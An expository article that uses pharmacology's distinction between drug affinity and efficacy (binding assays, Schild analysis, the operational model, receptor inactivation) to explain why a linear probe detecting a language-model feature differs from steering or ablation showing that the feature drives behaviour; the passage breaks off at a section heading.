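# Affinity and efficacy in interpretability: telling a feature that a probe detects from one that drives behaviour

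## Affinity and efficacy, probes and steering

In pharmacology, affinity is how tightly a drug binds to its target, and efficacy is how strongly the bound drug makes that target respond. Some drugs bind very tightly but produce no response. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has a similar problem. Researchers can often read a piece of information from a language model's internal state, for instance that a person named in the prompt is invented, and then find that altering this part of the state does not change the model's answers. Detecting information and showing that it drives behaviour therefore require different experiments.

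### Binding and response at a receptor

The modern idea of efficacy dates from 1956, when the Edinburgh pharmacologist R. P. Stephenson tested a series of closely related chemicals on guinea pig intestine and measured how far the muscle contracted. Some of the compounds had about the same potency (the dose a drug needs for a given effect, usually half its maximum), but their maximum effects differed, according to Kenakin's *New concepts in pharmacological efficacy at 7TM receptors* (2012). Binding alone cannot explain this difference, because a high enough dose of any of the compounds fills practically every receptor. If all filled receptors behaved alike, every compound would have the same maximum effect. Stephenson concluded that some drugs produce a larger response from each receptor they fill than others do, and he called this property efficacy.

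Before Stephenson, A. J. Clark had distinguished a drug's capacity to bind from its capacity to excite in 1937, and E. J. Ariëns had proposed a scale of "intrinsic activity" in 1954 that ran from zero, for no visible effect, to one, for the full response of the tissue. Ariëns's scale describes a drug in one tissue only. Oxymetazoline, Kenakin's example, produces the full response in one rat muscle and only part of it in another. Stephenson's efficacy also depended on the tissue, but it came with a practical reason to separate binding from activation, which Colquhoun (2005) explains in *Stephenson, affinity and efficacy in 2005*. The parts of a molecule that make it bind may not be the parts that make it activate the receptor, so a chemist who alters a drug and sees a weaker effect has to know whether binding or activation has changed.

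A receptor is a large molecule, usually a protein, through which a drug or a natural messenger such as a hormone changes what a cell does. A ligand is anything that binds to a receptor, and occupancy is the fraction of receptors with a ligand bound at a given moment. Pharmacologists express affinity as a dissociation constant, *K*<sub>A</sub>. In the simplest case, this is the concentration at which the ligand occupies half the receptors, so a smaller constant means tighter binding.

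Pharmacologists classify ligands by efficacy. A full agonist activates its receptors strongly enough to produce the tissue's largest possible response. A partial agonist produces a smaller maximum response, however high the dose. An antagonist binds without activating the receptor and acts only by keeping agonists out. A University of Leeds glossary describes it as having "affinity, but no efficacy". Some receptors are partly active even with nothing bound to them, and an inverse agonist lowers that background activity.

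Most of these classes include familiar drugs that bind to the mu-opioid receptor, through which morphine relieves pain and slows breathing. In *Uniform assessment and ranking of opioid Mu receptor binding constants*, Volpe, McMahon Tobin and colleagues (2011) measured how much of each drug it took to displace half of a radioactive ligand from membranes carrying the human receptor. From this they calculated each drug's binding constant in nanomolar (nM).

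| Drug | Binding constant (nM) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Buprenorphine | 0.22 | partial agonist |
| Morphine | 1.17 | full agonist |
| Fentanyl | 1.35 | full agonist |
| Naloxone | 1.52 | antagonist |

Binding constants alone don't show what effect a drug will have. Fentanyl and naloxone bind almost equally tightly to opioid receptors, but fentanyl can stop a person's breathing and naloxone is the antidote. Buprenorphine binds about six times more tightly than fentanyl but is only a partial agonist. Alonso-Carrasco, Quintana-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Insights into the Distinct Pharmacological Mechanisms of Buprenorphine*, found a similar gap in binding with a different assay, in which buprenorphine occupied half the receptors at 0.5 nM, while morphine needed 12 nM. They also note that buprenorphine's effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises, which is one reason doctors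 consider it among the safest opioids.

When Volpe and colleagues reviewed earlier measurements of morphine's binding constant, they found values from 0.26 to 611 nM, so a comparison like the one above needs figures from a single assay. Higham and Colquhoun (2024) explain a further problem with agonists in *The affinity–efficacy problem*. Activating a receptor also makes it hold the ligand more tightly, so a measurement of an agonist's binding partly reflects its efficacy.

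The standard example of an inverse agonist comes from a close relative, the delta-opioid receptor. In 1989 Costa and Herz showed that the compound ICI 174864 reduced the receptor's spontaneous activity in cultured cells, and that an antagonist blocked the reduction. Kenakin credits this work with showing that efficacy can be negative as well as positive.

The measured difference in efficacy between drugs depends on where in the signalling pathway the experimenter measures it. *Fentanyl decreases blood oxygen more than furanylfentanyl despite similar effects on breathing* compares fentanyl and morphine with furanylfentanyl, a chemical relative of fentanyl. All three bound to the receptor about equally well. In an assay of the first signalling step, furanylfentanyl reached only 20% of the maximum response to a standard full agonist. In an assay further downstream, which measured inhibition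 of an enzyme inside the cell, all three drugs reached the maximum because the cell amplifies the signal along the way. This amplification gives a tissue spare receptors, meaning more than it needs for a full response. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* (Buchwald, 2019) cites an extreme case in which histamine produces nearly its full effect on guinea pig intestine while occupying about 2% of the receptors.

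The furanylfentanyl experiments also measured how strongly each drug recruited a protein that typically pulls the receptor inside the cell. Fentanyl reached 65% of the reference drug's maximum, morphine 35% and furanylfentanyl 17%. Morphine had matched fentanyl on the enzyme but fell well short of it on this measure. A drug's efficacy depends on which response is measured, so a single overall figure can mislead.

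### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model computes the next token from the final total.

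A feature is a property of the text or of the model's state that activations represent, such as "this entity is invented". Much of interpretability assumes that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where *x* is the activation, each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of that feature present. A vector of length one in this space is a direction. If the directions are nearly at right angles to one another and only a few features are present at once, multiplying *x* and *v<sub>i</sub>* entry by entry and adding up the products (their inner product) gives back approximately *a<sub>i</sub>*.

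Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activation after it processes a name is *x* = (3, 1), and the direction for "invented" is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The reading of the feature is their inner product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

A linear probe is a classifier built on such a reading. Researchers collect labelled activations from examples with and without the feature, then fit the weights and threshold that best separate the two groups. A probe with weights *v* and a threshold of 2 would classify the name above as invented. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe only reads activations, so it doesn't change how the model runs.

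Steering changes the activation while the model is running. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) write the new activation as *x* + *αv* in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, where *v* may be the weights of a probe or a vector obtained another way. The multiple *α* is the steering strength, and a negative value moves the activation in the opposite direction. With *α* = 4, the activation (3, 1) becomes (5.4, 4.2) and the probe's reading rises from 2.6 to 6.6. The later layers compute from the new activation, and the researcher checks whether the output changes, for example whether the model now treats a real person as fictitious.

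Ablation removes the component of the activation along a direction. In this example, subtracting 2.6 times *v* leaves (1.44, −1.08). The reading is then zero, and the part of the activation at right angles to *v* is unchanged. Steering shows how adding more of the feature can affect behaviour, while ablation shows whether behaviour depends on the amount already there. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

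*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes and steering to study a model's decision whether to call a tool, which means handing part of its task to an outside program. The researchers trained a separate probe at every fourth layer and at nine token positions, from just before the model starts writing to the token where it commits to a decision. For steering, they used a mean difference, the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. They computed it from activations before the model had written anything, then added or subtracted it at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. An accurate probe at the earliest position would show that the coming decision can already be read from the activations there. The steering runs test whether the direction helps produce that decision.

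### Information that a model holds without using

A good probe proves that the activations contain enough information to separate two kinds of example, but later layers may not use that information. Fitting rewards the probe for separating the labelled examples, so it can rely on any property that correlates with the label. If the invented names in a training set are longer than the real ones, a probe for "invented" can score well by detecting length. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, gives this limitation as its reason for steering. It tests whether adding the difference between two classes of image makes the model caption a picture from one class as if it belonged to the other.

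Wattenberg and Viégas pointed to several reports from 2023 and 2024 in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it, and called this a "predict/control discrepancy". Stray correlations of the kind just described are one cause. They also proposed a subtler one, in which the probe detects a real trace of the feature but its vector still points in the wrong direction for steering.

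Their hypothetical example concerns toxic language. Imagine a layer that does nothing except copy information about the previous token into the current one, after scrambling it with a fixed matrix *A* so that the two do not get confused:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If *v* is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after it there are two such directions, *v* for a toxic current token and *Av* for a toxic previous one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. Any toxicity the probe detects there came from the previous token, so the probe learns *Av* and may predict very well. The researcher then subtracts *Av* to make the model less toxic, but this does little if the next word depends much more on *v*, as it may. The most effective change would probably subtract some of each, and finding the right proportions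 would require experiments on the output. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, but it does show that steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe is accurate.

Later measurements also show this discrepancy and suggest what distinguishes the directions that work. Bhalla and colleagues tried to steer four language models into mentioning simple topics, such as coffee, chess or yoga, in reply to open-ended prompts. Probes did worse than the logit lens, which takes its directions from the matrix that converts the model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens. They think this is probably because the probes had learned spurious correlations. The comparison somewhat favours the logit lens, because success meant producing particular words and the logit lens derives its directions from words. The models were also small, with at most eight billion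 parameters.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers a wider range of behaviours, 50 in all. It measured how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples lay and how strongly the model showed each behaviour under steering, and found no meaningful relationship between the two. This rules out the assumption that a feature which stands out clearly in the activations will be easy to steer. The result does not prove that a probe's accuracy is uninformative too, because the distance between two groups is a cruder measure.

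*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering success could be predicted by a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering achieved. Some concepts were present in the activations at earlier layers but not yet lined up with the output. Steering them had no effect at those layers and worked only at late ones, such as layer 22 of a Gemma model. This is close to Stephenson's situation, because the concept can be read at both depths but its presence alone does not determine whether steering produces a response.

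### The order of the tests

The methods that pharmacologists use to measure binding and response supply the pattern for testing a probe, although their difficulties come along with them. For someone who already has a probe, the work goes in this order:

1. Decide what corresponds to binding in a language model, which has no receptors for anything to attach to.
2. Check whether the probe has detected the feature itself or something that accompanies it in the training examples.
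3. Choose the direction to steer along, which need not be the probe's own.
4. If a sparse autoencoder is available (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary), sort its features by what activates them and by what they change.
5. Steer at a range of strengths and measure the response at each, as a pharmacologist plots effect against dose.
6. Test whether the model relies on the feature, by ablation or by activation patching, which replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another.
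7. Combine the results into a verdict about a particular behaviour, with allowance for the ways in which features differ from binding sites.

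## How pharmacologists measure the two, and why they are hard to separate

### The binding assay

To measure affinity, a researcher makes a radioactive version of the drug, mixes it with tissue or cell membranes that carry the receptor, waits until binding and unbinding balance, and counts the radioactivity that stays attached. Some of the drug sticks to things other than the receptor, so the researcher repeats the count with a large excess of an unlabelled ligand, which takes up nearly all the receptors, and subtracts the radioactivity that remains. This correction isn't enough when binding to the receptor is weak compared with the background. As a doctoral student in Edinburgh in the early 1960s, Colquhoun tried to measure labelled antibodies binding to lung tissue, but the background hid any real binding.

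Repeating the count at rising concentrations gives a saturation curve. In SBFTE's *Affinity vs. potency and their constants Kd and Ki* (2026), Brazil's pharmacology society calls this a simple and direct way to measure affinity. If the receptors are identical and bind the drug independently of one another, the fraction *p* that the drug occupies at concentration [A] is

$$p = \frac{[A]}{[A] + K_A}$$

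*K*<sub>A</sub> is the concentration at which the drug occupies half the receptors. At nine times that concentration, it occupies 90% of them. *K*<sub>A</sub> also equals the rate constant for the drug leaving the receptor divided by the rate constant for it attaching.

Making a radioactive version of every drug would be laborious. Laboratories therefore often label one ligand and let the unlabelled drugs displace it, as in the opioid comparison in the previous section. The result depends on how much labelled ligand is competing for the receptors, so it needs a correction:

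$$K_i = \frac{IC_{50}}{1 + [L]/K_L}$$

Here *IC*<sub>50</sub> is the concentration of drug that displaces half the labelled ligand, [L] is the concentration of that ligand, and *K*<sub>L</sub> and *K*<sub>i</sub> are the dissociation constants of the ligand and the drug. In *Applications and limitations of fitting of the operational model*, Jakubík, Randáková and colleagues (2019) used 1 nM of a labelled antagonist with a dissociation constant of about 0.28 nM. At those values, the uncorrected *IC*<sub>50</sub> is about 4.6 times *K*<sub>i</sub>.

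### Response curves and Schild's method

A concentration–response curve measures a drug's effect. In a typical experiment, described in *Pharmacological analysis of α1-adrenoceptors* (Stam, 2000), Stam and P. H. Van der Graaf cut rings about 2 mm long from small arteries of the rat gut, mounted each in a bath, added noradrenaline in steps from 10 nM to 30 µM, and recorded how hard the muscle contracted. The curve has a maximum and a midpoint, the *EC*<sub>50</sub>, which averaged about 200 nM. A steering curve has the same layout, with steering strength in place of concentration.

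An antagonist produces no contraction, but it does shift the agonist's curve. If the two compete for the same site, more agonist can always overcome the antagonist, so the curve moves to the right and its maximum stays the same. Heinz Schild's method uses the size of that shift. Suppose that a concentration [B] of antagonist makes it necessary to use *r* times as much agonist for the same response. Then

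$$r - 1 = \frac{[B]}{K_B}$$

where *K*<sub>B</sub> is the antagonist's dissociation constant. If 90 nM of antagonist makes a tenfold increase in agonist necessary, *r* − 1 is 9 and *K*<sub>B</sub> is 10 nM. In practice researchers test several antagonist concentrations and plot the logarithm of *r* − 1 against the logarithm of [B]. A straight line with a slope of one is what simple competition predicts.

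Pharmacologists call this a null method. It doesn't require knowing how the tissue turns active receptors into contraction, because it compares two situations in the same tissue that produce the same response and therefore have the same number of active receptors. The choice of agonist should therefore not affect the result. Stam found this for the antagonist prazosin, whose estimated constant stayed between about 1.6 and 5.1 nM when different agonists contracted the arteries.

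### The operational model

Comparing two agonists requires some account of how occupancy becomes response. James Black and Paul Leff supplied one in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism* (1983). They started from the observation that concentration–response curves commonly have the same shape as the binding curve, a hyperbola that climbs and then flattens. If binding follows the equation above, the relation between occupied receptors and response must be a hyperbola too. Black and Leff wrote [*R*<sub>0</sub>] for the total concentration of receptors and *K*<sub>E</sub> for the concentration of occupied receptors that produces half of *E*<sub>max</sub>, the largest response the system can give. Combining the two hyperbolas gives

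$$\text{response} = \frac{E_{max}\,\tau\,[A]}{[A](\tau + 1) + K_A}, \qquad \tau = \frac{[R_0]}{K_E}$$

The number *τ* (tau) is the model's measure of efficacy. It is large when the tissue has many receptors or when the drug needs to occupy only a few of them for a strong response. The midpoint and the maximum follow from the equation:

$$EC_{50} = \frac{K_A}{1 + \tau}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \frac{E_{max}\,\tau}{1 + \tau}$$

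Because *τ* depends on the number of receptors, it describes a drug in a particular tissue. Jakubík and colleagues tested this part of the model with five hamster cell lines that carried different amounts of the same muscarinic acetylcholine receptor. The amount varied 13-fold, from 0.87 to 11.4 picomoles per milligram of protein. Across the five lines, the *τ* of the agonist carbachol rose almost exactly in proportion to the amount of receptor, from 0.52 to 6.75.

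Potency also depends on which step of the signalling pathway is measured. In one of these cell lines, carbachol's *EC*<sub>50</sub> was about 170 nM for activation of the pathway's first protein and about 11 nM for the release of calcium further downstream. The estimate of *K*<sub>A</sub> was nearly the same in both assays, and the extra potency came from amplification inside the cell.

### Two drugs with the same potency

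Suppose drug X has a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 100 nM and a *τ* of 9, while drug Y binds ten times more weakly, with a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 1000 nM, but has a *τ* of 99. Dividing each *K*<sub>A</sub> by 1 + *τ* gives both drugs an *EC*<sub>50</sub> of 10 nM. Their maxima are 0.90 and 0.99 of *E*<sub>max</sub>, so their curves are practically the same, and the scatter of a real experiment could easily hide the difference.

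Robert Furchgott's method, published in 1966, separates affinity and efficacy by destroying some of the receptors. The researcher records a curve, briefly treats the tissue with a compound that permanently binds the receptors, washes away the excess, and records a second curve. If the treatment inactivates 90% of the receptors, [*R*<sub>0</sub>] and *τ* both fall to a tenth of their former values. *K*<sub>A</sub> does not change, because the surviving receptors are the same as before.

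| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| *K*<sub>A</sub> | 100 nM | 1000 nM |
| *τ* with all receptors | 9 | 99 |
| *EC*<sub>50</sub> with all receptors | 10 nM | 10 nM |
| Maximum with all receptors | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| *τ* with 10% of receptors | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| *EC*<sub>50</sub> with 10% of receptors | 53 nM | 92 nM |
| Maximum with 10% of receptors | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Drug X loses almost half its maximum, and drug Y loses hardly any. Most of the receptors were spare for drug Y, but spare receptors still contribute by making a tissue sensitive to low concentrations. With all the receptors present, drug Y reached half its maximum at 10 nM, when it occupied only 1% of them. After the loss of receptors, it needed 92 nM. Spare receptors are no different from the others, and how many are spare depends on the drug. Drug X occupies 9% of the receptors at its *EC*<sub>50</sub> and has far fewer to spare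 in the same tissue.

A partial agonist can therefore look like a full one, as furanylfentanyl did. Jakubík and colleagues found the same with pilocarpine, which reached 35% of the system's maximum response at the first signalling step and 95% in the calcium assay.

Furchgott's method can also give a value for *K*<sub>A</sub>. As in Schild's method, the researcher compares concentrations that produce equal responses, here [A] before the treatment and [A′] after it. If a fraction *q* of the receptors survives, equal numbers of occupied receptors require

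$$\frac{1}{[A]} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{[A']} + \frac{1-q}{q\,K_A}$$

A plot of 1/[A] against 1/[A′] should be a straight line, and *K*<sub>A</sub> is its slope minus one, divided by its intercept. Drug X, for instance, produces a response of 0.3 at 5 nM before the treatment and at 90.9 nM after it. For a response of 0.4, the concentrations are 8 nM and 286 nM. The line through these points has a slope of 10 and an intercept of 0.09, so *K*<sub>A</sub> is 9/0.09, or 100 nM. Colquhoun (1973) reviewed such experiments and reported that they usually gave the predicted straight line, and that the constants agreed quite well with those from other methods.

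### Errors in fitting the model

Researchers now usually fit the operational model to the curves by computer, which can produce impressive-looking numbers that the data cannot support. A single curve has two informative features, a midpoint and a maximum, but the model has three unknowns, *K*<sub>A</sub>, *τ* and *E*<sub>max</sub>. The model predicts exactly drug X's curve for a drug with a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 100 nM and a *τ* of 9 in a tissue whose *E*<sub>max</sub> is 1, and also for a drug with a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 20 nM and a *τ* of 1 in a tissue whose *E*<sub>max</sub> is 1.8.

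Jakubík and colleagues showed how serious this problem is using simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated responses at 13 concentrations for an agonist with a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 1 µM and added 3% noise. When the true *τ* was 10, fitting the single curve gave an estimate of 10.28, with a standard deviation of 8,530,181. The estimate was close only because they had started the fitting program at the correct answer, and when they started it elsewhere, it settled on wrong values.

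A second curve from the same tissue, measured after some of its receptors have been inactivated, makes the problem solvable in principle. Stam and Van der Graaf tried this on the arteries, using phenoxybenzamine to inactivate receptors. The strongest treatment, 1 nM for 15 minutes, cut noradrenaline's maximum to about 12% of the reference contraction. Adding prazosin, which occupies the same receptors reversibly, during a similar treatment protected the tissue completely, so phenoxybenzamine was acting only through those receptors. They fitted the model to 19 pairs of curves, and the fits looked good.

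The estimates, however, were poor. *K*<sub>A</sub> differed about twentyfold between arteries, even though the drug and the type of tissue were the same, and arteries with a high estimate of *K*<sub>A</sub> usually had a high estimate of *τ*. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between affinity and efficacy was −0.80. *K*<sub>A</sub> and *τ* rose together in nearly the proportion that leaves the *EC*<sub>50</sub> unchanged, the same trade-off that makes drugs X and Y hard to tell apart.

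To find the cause, Stam and Van der Graaf simulated 100 pairs of curves from a single set of true values and added realistic noise. The individual estimates of affinity and efficacy varied about a hundredfold and were even more strongly correlated, which showed that measurement error alone could produce the pattern. The averages over all 100 pairs were close to the true values, so the method is usable with many tissues but unreliable with only one.

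The remedy is to give the fitting program more information. When Jakubík and colleagues fitted five simulated curves together and required them to share *E*<sub>max</sub> and *K*<sub>A</sub>, the standard deviation of *τ* fell to between roughly 8% and 24% of its value. Fixing *K*<sub>A</sub> at its correct value also helped, except with the weakest agonist, whose *τ* still had an error of 68%.

In a real experiment, the value to fix would have to come from a binding assay under the same conditions as the response, and this approach failed in their cells. Carbachol's constant was about 23 µM in the binding assay but about 0.34 µM when estimated from the responses. With the binding value, the model predicted that carbachol would have practically the same maximum in every cell line, but the maximum varied. They attribute this to the assay detecting binding only to receptors in an inactive shape.

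They therefore proposed a fit in two steps that needs no binding assay. In the first step, the researcher reads the maximum and the *EC*<sub>50</sub> from each curve, without using the model, and plots one against the other. The model predicts a straight line:

$$\text{maximum} = E_{max} - \frac{E_{max}}{K_A}\,EC_{50}$$

The line meets the vertical axis at *E*<sub>max</sub> and the horizontal axis at *K*<sub>A</sub>. The points for drug X's two curves, with maxima of 0.90 and 0.47 at 10 and 53 nM, lie on a line that meets the axes at 1 and 100 nM, as they should. In the second step, the researcher holds these two values fixed and fits only *τ*. On the simulated curve whose true *τ* was 10, this gave 11.04 with a standard deviation of 0.48. This estimate is much better but still 10% too high, and the stated error is too small to cover the gap because the second step treats *E*<sub>max</sub>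 and *K*<sub>A</sub> as exactly known.

The procedure needs at least three cell lines with substantially different numbers of receptors, or two if the researcher combines results from several agonists. It also needs values of *τ* between about 0.1 and 100. If *τ* is above this range for every agonist, Jakubík and colleagues recommend inactivating receptors until it falls within the range.

### The affinity–efficacy problem

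Better fitting does not settle the more basic problem of what *K*<sub>A</sub> means for an agonist. In his 1956 paper, Stephenson assumed that occupancy depends on affinity alone. In the mid-1980s Colquhoun asked him whether by occupancy he meant what a binding experiment measures, and Stephenson said yes. Colquhoun concluded that the theory was wrong and published his argument in 1987.

The argument uses a mechanism that José del Castillo and Bernard Katz had proposed back in 1957. An agonist A first binds to a receptor R, and the occupied receptor can then change into an active shape, R\*:

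$$A + R \;\rightleftharpoons\; AR \;\rightleftharpoons\; AR^*$$

The dissociation constant of the first step is *K*<sub>A</sub>. The equilibrium constant of the second step, *E*, is the ratio of active to inactive drug-bound receptors. An *E* of 20 means 20 of these receptors are active for every inactive one. The first step corresponds to affinity in Stephenson's sense and the second to efficacy.

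A binding assay counts radioactive drug on the receptors and cannot distinguish AR from AR\*. For every receptor in the state AR there are *E* more in the state AR\*, so the assay finds 1 + *E* times as much bound drug, relative to empty receptors, as the first step alone would produce. The binding curve keeps its usual shape, but its midpoint moves to

$$K_{eff} = \frac{K_A}{1 + E}$$

Higham and Colquhoun work this out for three agonists that all have a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 100 nM.

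| *E* | Receptors active at saturation | Midpoint of the binding curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 nM |
| 20 | 95.2% | 4.8 nM |
| 1000 | 99.9% | 0.1 nM |

The measured affinities differ 500-fold although all three drugs fit the binding site equally well. A chemist who modified the strongest agonist and saw its binding weaken from 0.1 to 50 nM would probably conclude that the change had damaged the fit, even though it had affected only activation. An antagonist has an *E* of zero, so its *K*<sub>eff</sub> equals its *K*<sub>A</sub>. This is why Schild's method is sound for antagonists and similar methods failed for agonists.

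Measuring the response does not help much to separate affinity from efficacy. If the response is proportional to the number of active receptors, its curve has the same midpoint as the binding curve. The maximum depends only on *E*, but most experiments can't distinguish a maximum of 95.2% from one of 99.9%, so it stops being informative above an *E* of about 10 or 20. Outside a few special cases, researchers also don't know what fraction of receptors is active when the tissue gives its largest response.

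Furchgott's method and the operational model have the same problem, because both assume Stephenson's relation between occupancy and affinity. According to Higham and Colquhoun, the affinity these methods yield is at best *K*<sub>eff</sub>. The 100 nM recovered for drug X might therefore come from a drug with a constant of 2000 nM for its first binding step and an *E* of 19. The two-step fit would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the same quantity.

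Some people with startle disease, an inherited condition that makes them stiffen violently at sudden noise, have a mutation that changes an amino acid at the site where glycine binds to its receptor. The mutation raises the concentration of glycine needed for half the maximum effect (*EC*<sub>50</sub>) from 0.23 to 0.71 mM. *The Startle Disease Mutation E103K Impairs Activation* reports that a loss of efficacy explains the entire increase, even though it looks like weaker binding. With plenty of glycine, the normal receptor's channel was open 98.7% of the time and the mutant's 73%, which corresponds to a 20- to 25-fold fall in efficacy. Because the receptor needs three glycine molecules to open effectively, *EC*<sub>50</sub> should rise by about the cube root of that, or roughly threefold, which matches the measured increase.

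Researchers have separated affinity from efficacy for only one kind of receptor, ion channels, which include the glycine receptor. An electrode can record the current through a single channel as it opens and shuts, so the fraction of time the channel is open gives the response on an absolute scale. Researchers can estimate the rate of each step in the mechanism from how long the channel stays open or shut each time. In simulations under favourable conditions, this worked for mechanisms with up to 10 states and 14 unknown rates.

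These recordings also showed that some channels pass through a brief intermediate shape after binding and before opening, a step that the 1957 mechanism lacks. Partial agonists were poor at producing this shape, but once a channel was in it, they opened it about as well as full agonists did.

The receptor may link affinity and efficacy even when experimenters can measure them separately. Indurthi, Auerbach and Csanády (2023), in *Agonist efficiency links binding and gating in a nicotinic receptor*, analysed curves for 23 agonists and 53 mutations of a muscle receptor for acetylcholine. They estimated the share of each agonist's binding energy that goes into starting the receptor's change of shape, and these shares fell into five groups. Within a group, the strength of binding predicts efficacy, so a chemist could not freely alter one without the other, although they remain different properties.

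### Replies for G protein-coupled receptors

Most of the drugs in this section and the last act on G protein-coupled receptors, which pass the signal to a G protein inside the cell. Single-channel recording is not available for these receptors. Higham and Colquhoun point out that the simplest form of a standard mechanism for them has seven independent equilibrium constants, one describing the fit between the drug and its site and six reflecting various aspects of efficacy. They conclude that the mechanism is too complex for experimenters to measure an agonist's affinity and efficacy separately.

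Strange (2008) had argued more hopefully, in *Agonist binding, agonist affinity and agonist efficacy at G protein-coupled receptors*, that binding assays give quite accurate values of *K*<sub>A</sub> for many of these receptors if the experimenter prevents the G protein from attaching, for example by adding GTP, a small molecule that makes it detach. Much of the interference between activation and binding at these receptors comes from the G protein. A receptor holds agonists more tightly when a G protein is attached, and *Hunting for the high‐affinity state of G‐protein‐coupled receptors with agonist tracers* notes that a ligand's preference for the attached form correlates with its intrinsic activity. Preventing the attachment should therefore reduce the interference.

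In the simple mechanism, this means making *E* small. With a *K*<sub>A</sub> of 100 nM and an *E* of 0.1, the assay would give 91 nM, an error few pharmacologists would worry about. The reply assumes that little activation remains without the G protein, which may be true of some receptors and not others.

Later work on the β2-adrenoceptor, through which adrenaline widens the airways, supports part of Strange's account. *Agonist efficacy at the β2AR is driven by the faster association rate* found that more efficacious agonists made the receptor bind a piece of G protein faster. Efficacy did not correlate with how quickly the agonists themselves bound to the receptor or left it. Much of the efficacy at this receptor therefore seems to arise when the G protein binds, a step at which an experimenter can interfere with it.

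Strange also compared ways of calculating efficacy from response data, and found that multiplying the maximum response by the affinity constant and dividing by the *EC*<sub>50</sub> worked best across the full range from partial to full agonists. In the operational model, this equals *τ* when *E*<sub>max</sub> is 1. For drug X it is 0.90 × 100/10, or 9, and for drug Y it is 0.99 × 1000/10, or 99. The maximum alone can rank weak agonists but hardly separates strong ones, and including the *EC*<sub>50</sub> corrects this.

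Onaran and Costa defended the classical methods more generally in *Why classical receptor theory, which ignores allostery, can effectively measure the strength* (2024). Stephenson's theory left out allostery, in which binding at one place on a protein changes its shape elsewhere. They showed mathematically that equations that include allostery still contain the logic of the classical theory. The efficacy that researchers obtain from null methods or the operational model equals the factor by which binding favours activation, if the experiment meets certain conditions.

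This result is compatible with Colquhoun's criticism because it concerns efficacy. A pharmacologist with good curves can conclude that drug Y activates the receptor more strongly than drug X, and by how much. But the pharmacologist cannot determine the constant for the first binding step from measurements at equilibrium, a point for which Higham and Colquhoun cite Onaran and Costa's own paper.

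## Deciding what corresponds to binding in a language model

### The steps from presence to response

A drug acts in steps. Some of it reaches the fluid around the receptors, some of the receptors bind it, a fraction of the occupied receptors become active, and the tissue turns this activity into a response. Buchwald gives each step after the first its own parameter. *K*<sub>d</sub> is the dissociation constant, *ε* is the fraction of occupied receptors that are active, and *γ* is the amplification inside the cell, which equals 1 if there is none. At a drug concentration [L], the response as a fraction of the maximum is

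$$\frac{E}{E_{max}} = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma\,[L]}{(\varepsilon\gamma - \varepsilon + 1)[L] + K_d}$$

A drug that activates a quarter of the receptors it occupies can produce at most 25% of the maximum response without amplification, but up to 97% if *γ* is 100.

No step guarantees the next, so drug developers test them separately. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) describes the tests for drugs that act on the brain. Developers measure the drug's level in blood or spinal fluid to estimate whether enough of it arrives, use a scan with a radioactive tracer to see how much of the target it occupies, and run a functional test, such as recording the brain's electrical activity, to see whether it has an effect there. Zhu cites a review of 44 development programmes at Pfizer. Of the 14 with evidence for all three steps, 8 advanced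 from Phase 2 to Phase 3 trials, while none of the 12 with partial or no evidence did.

A feature in a language model also passes through several steps before it affects behaviour. These correspond roughly to the steps of a drug's action, as follows.

| Drug | Feature in a language model |
|---|---|
| Concentration around the receptors | Feature present in the activations |
| Occupancy of the receptors | Later layers read the feature |
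| Activation of the receptors | Output probabilities change |
| Response of the tissue | Behaviour changes |

This pairing is an inference from the structure of the two problems. Some work on steering uses pharmacological terms, but to describe the response. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the steering strength needed to produce half the effect in ordinary chat with the strength needed when the model works as an agent, and calls the difference a potency shift. Potency comes from the response curve, so this usage doesn't establish what corresponds to binding.

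### Why a probe is like a blood test

A probe's accuracy behaves more like a drug's concentration than its affinity, even though accuracy and affinity both seem to measure how well something recognises its target. Suppose a researcher keeps a model's first 15 layers and replaces the rest with layers trained for a different task. A probe on layer 15 scores exactly as before, because the activations there have not changed, but steering along its direction may now have completely different effects. Replacing a drug's receptor likewise leaves the drug's concentration the same, but it changes the affinity, which is a property of the ligand and receptor together.

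A probe is closer to a blood test than to a binding assay. The experimenter uses it to show that something is present, and it takes no part in the model's computation.

The counterpart of binding has to involve the layers that receive the feature. A reasonable candidate is how much their computation changes when the activation moves a short way along the feature's direction. This too is an inference, usually made from the change at the model's output, so affinity is still hard to separate from efficacy. A weak effect at the output could mean that the next layer hardly uses the direction or that a later layer cancels its contribution. Higham and Colquhoun call a constant microscopic if it describes a single step and macroscopic if it describes the net result of several, so a sensitivity measured at the output is macroscopic.

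### A model with two coordinates

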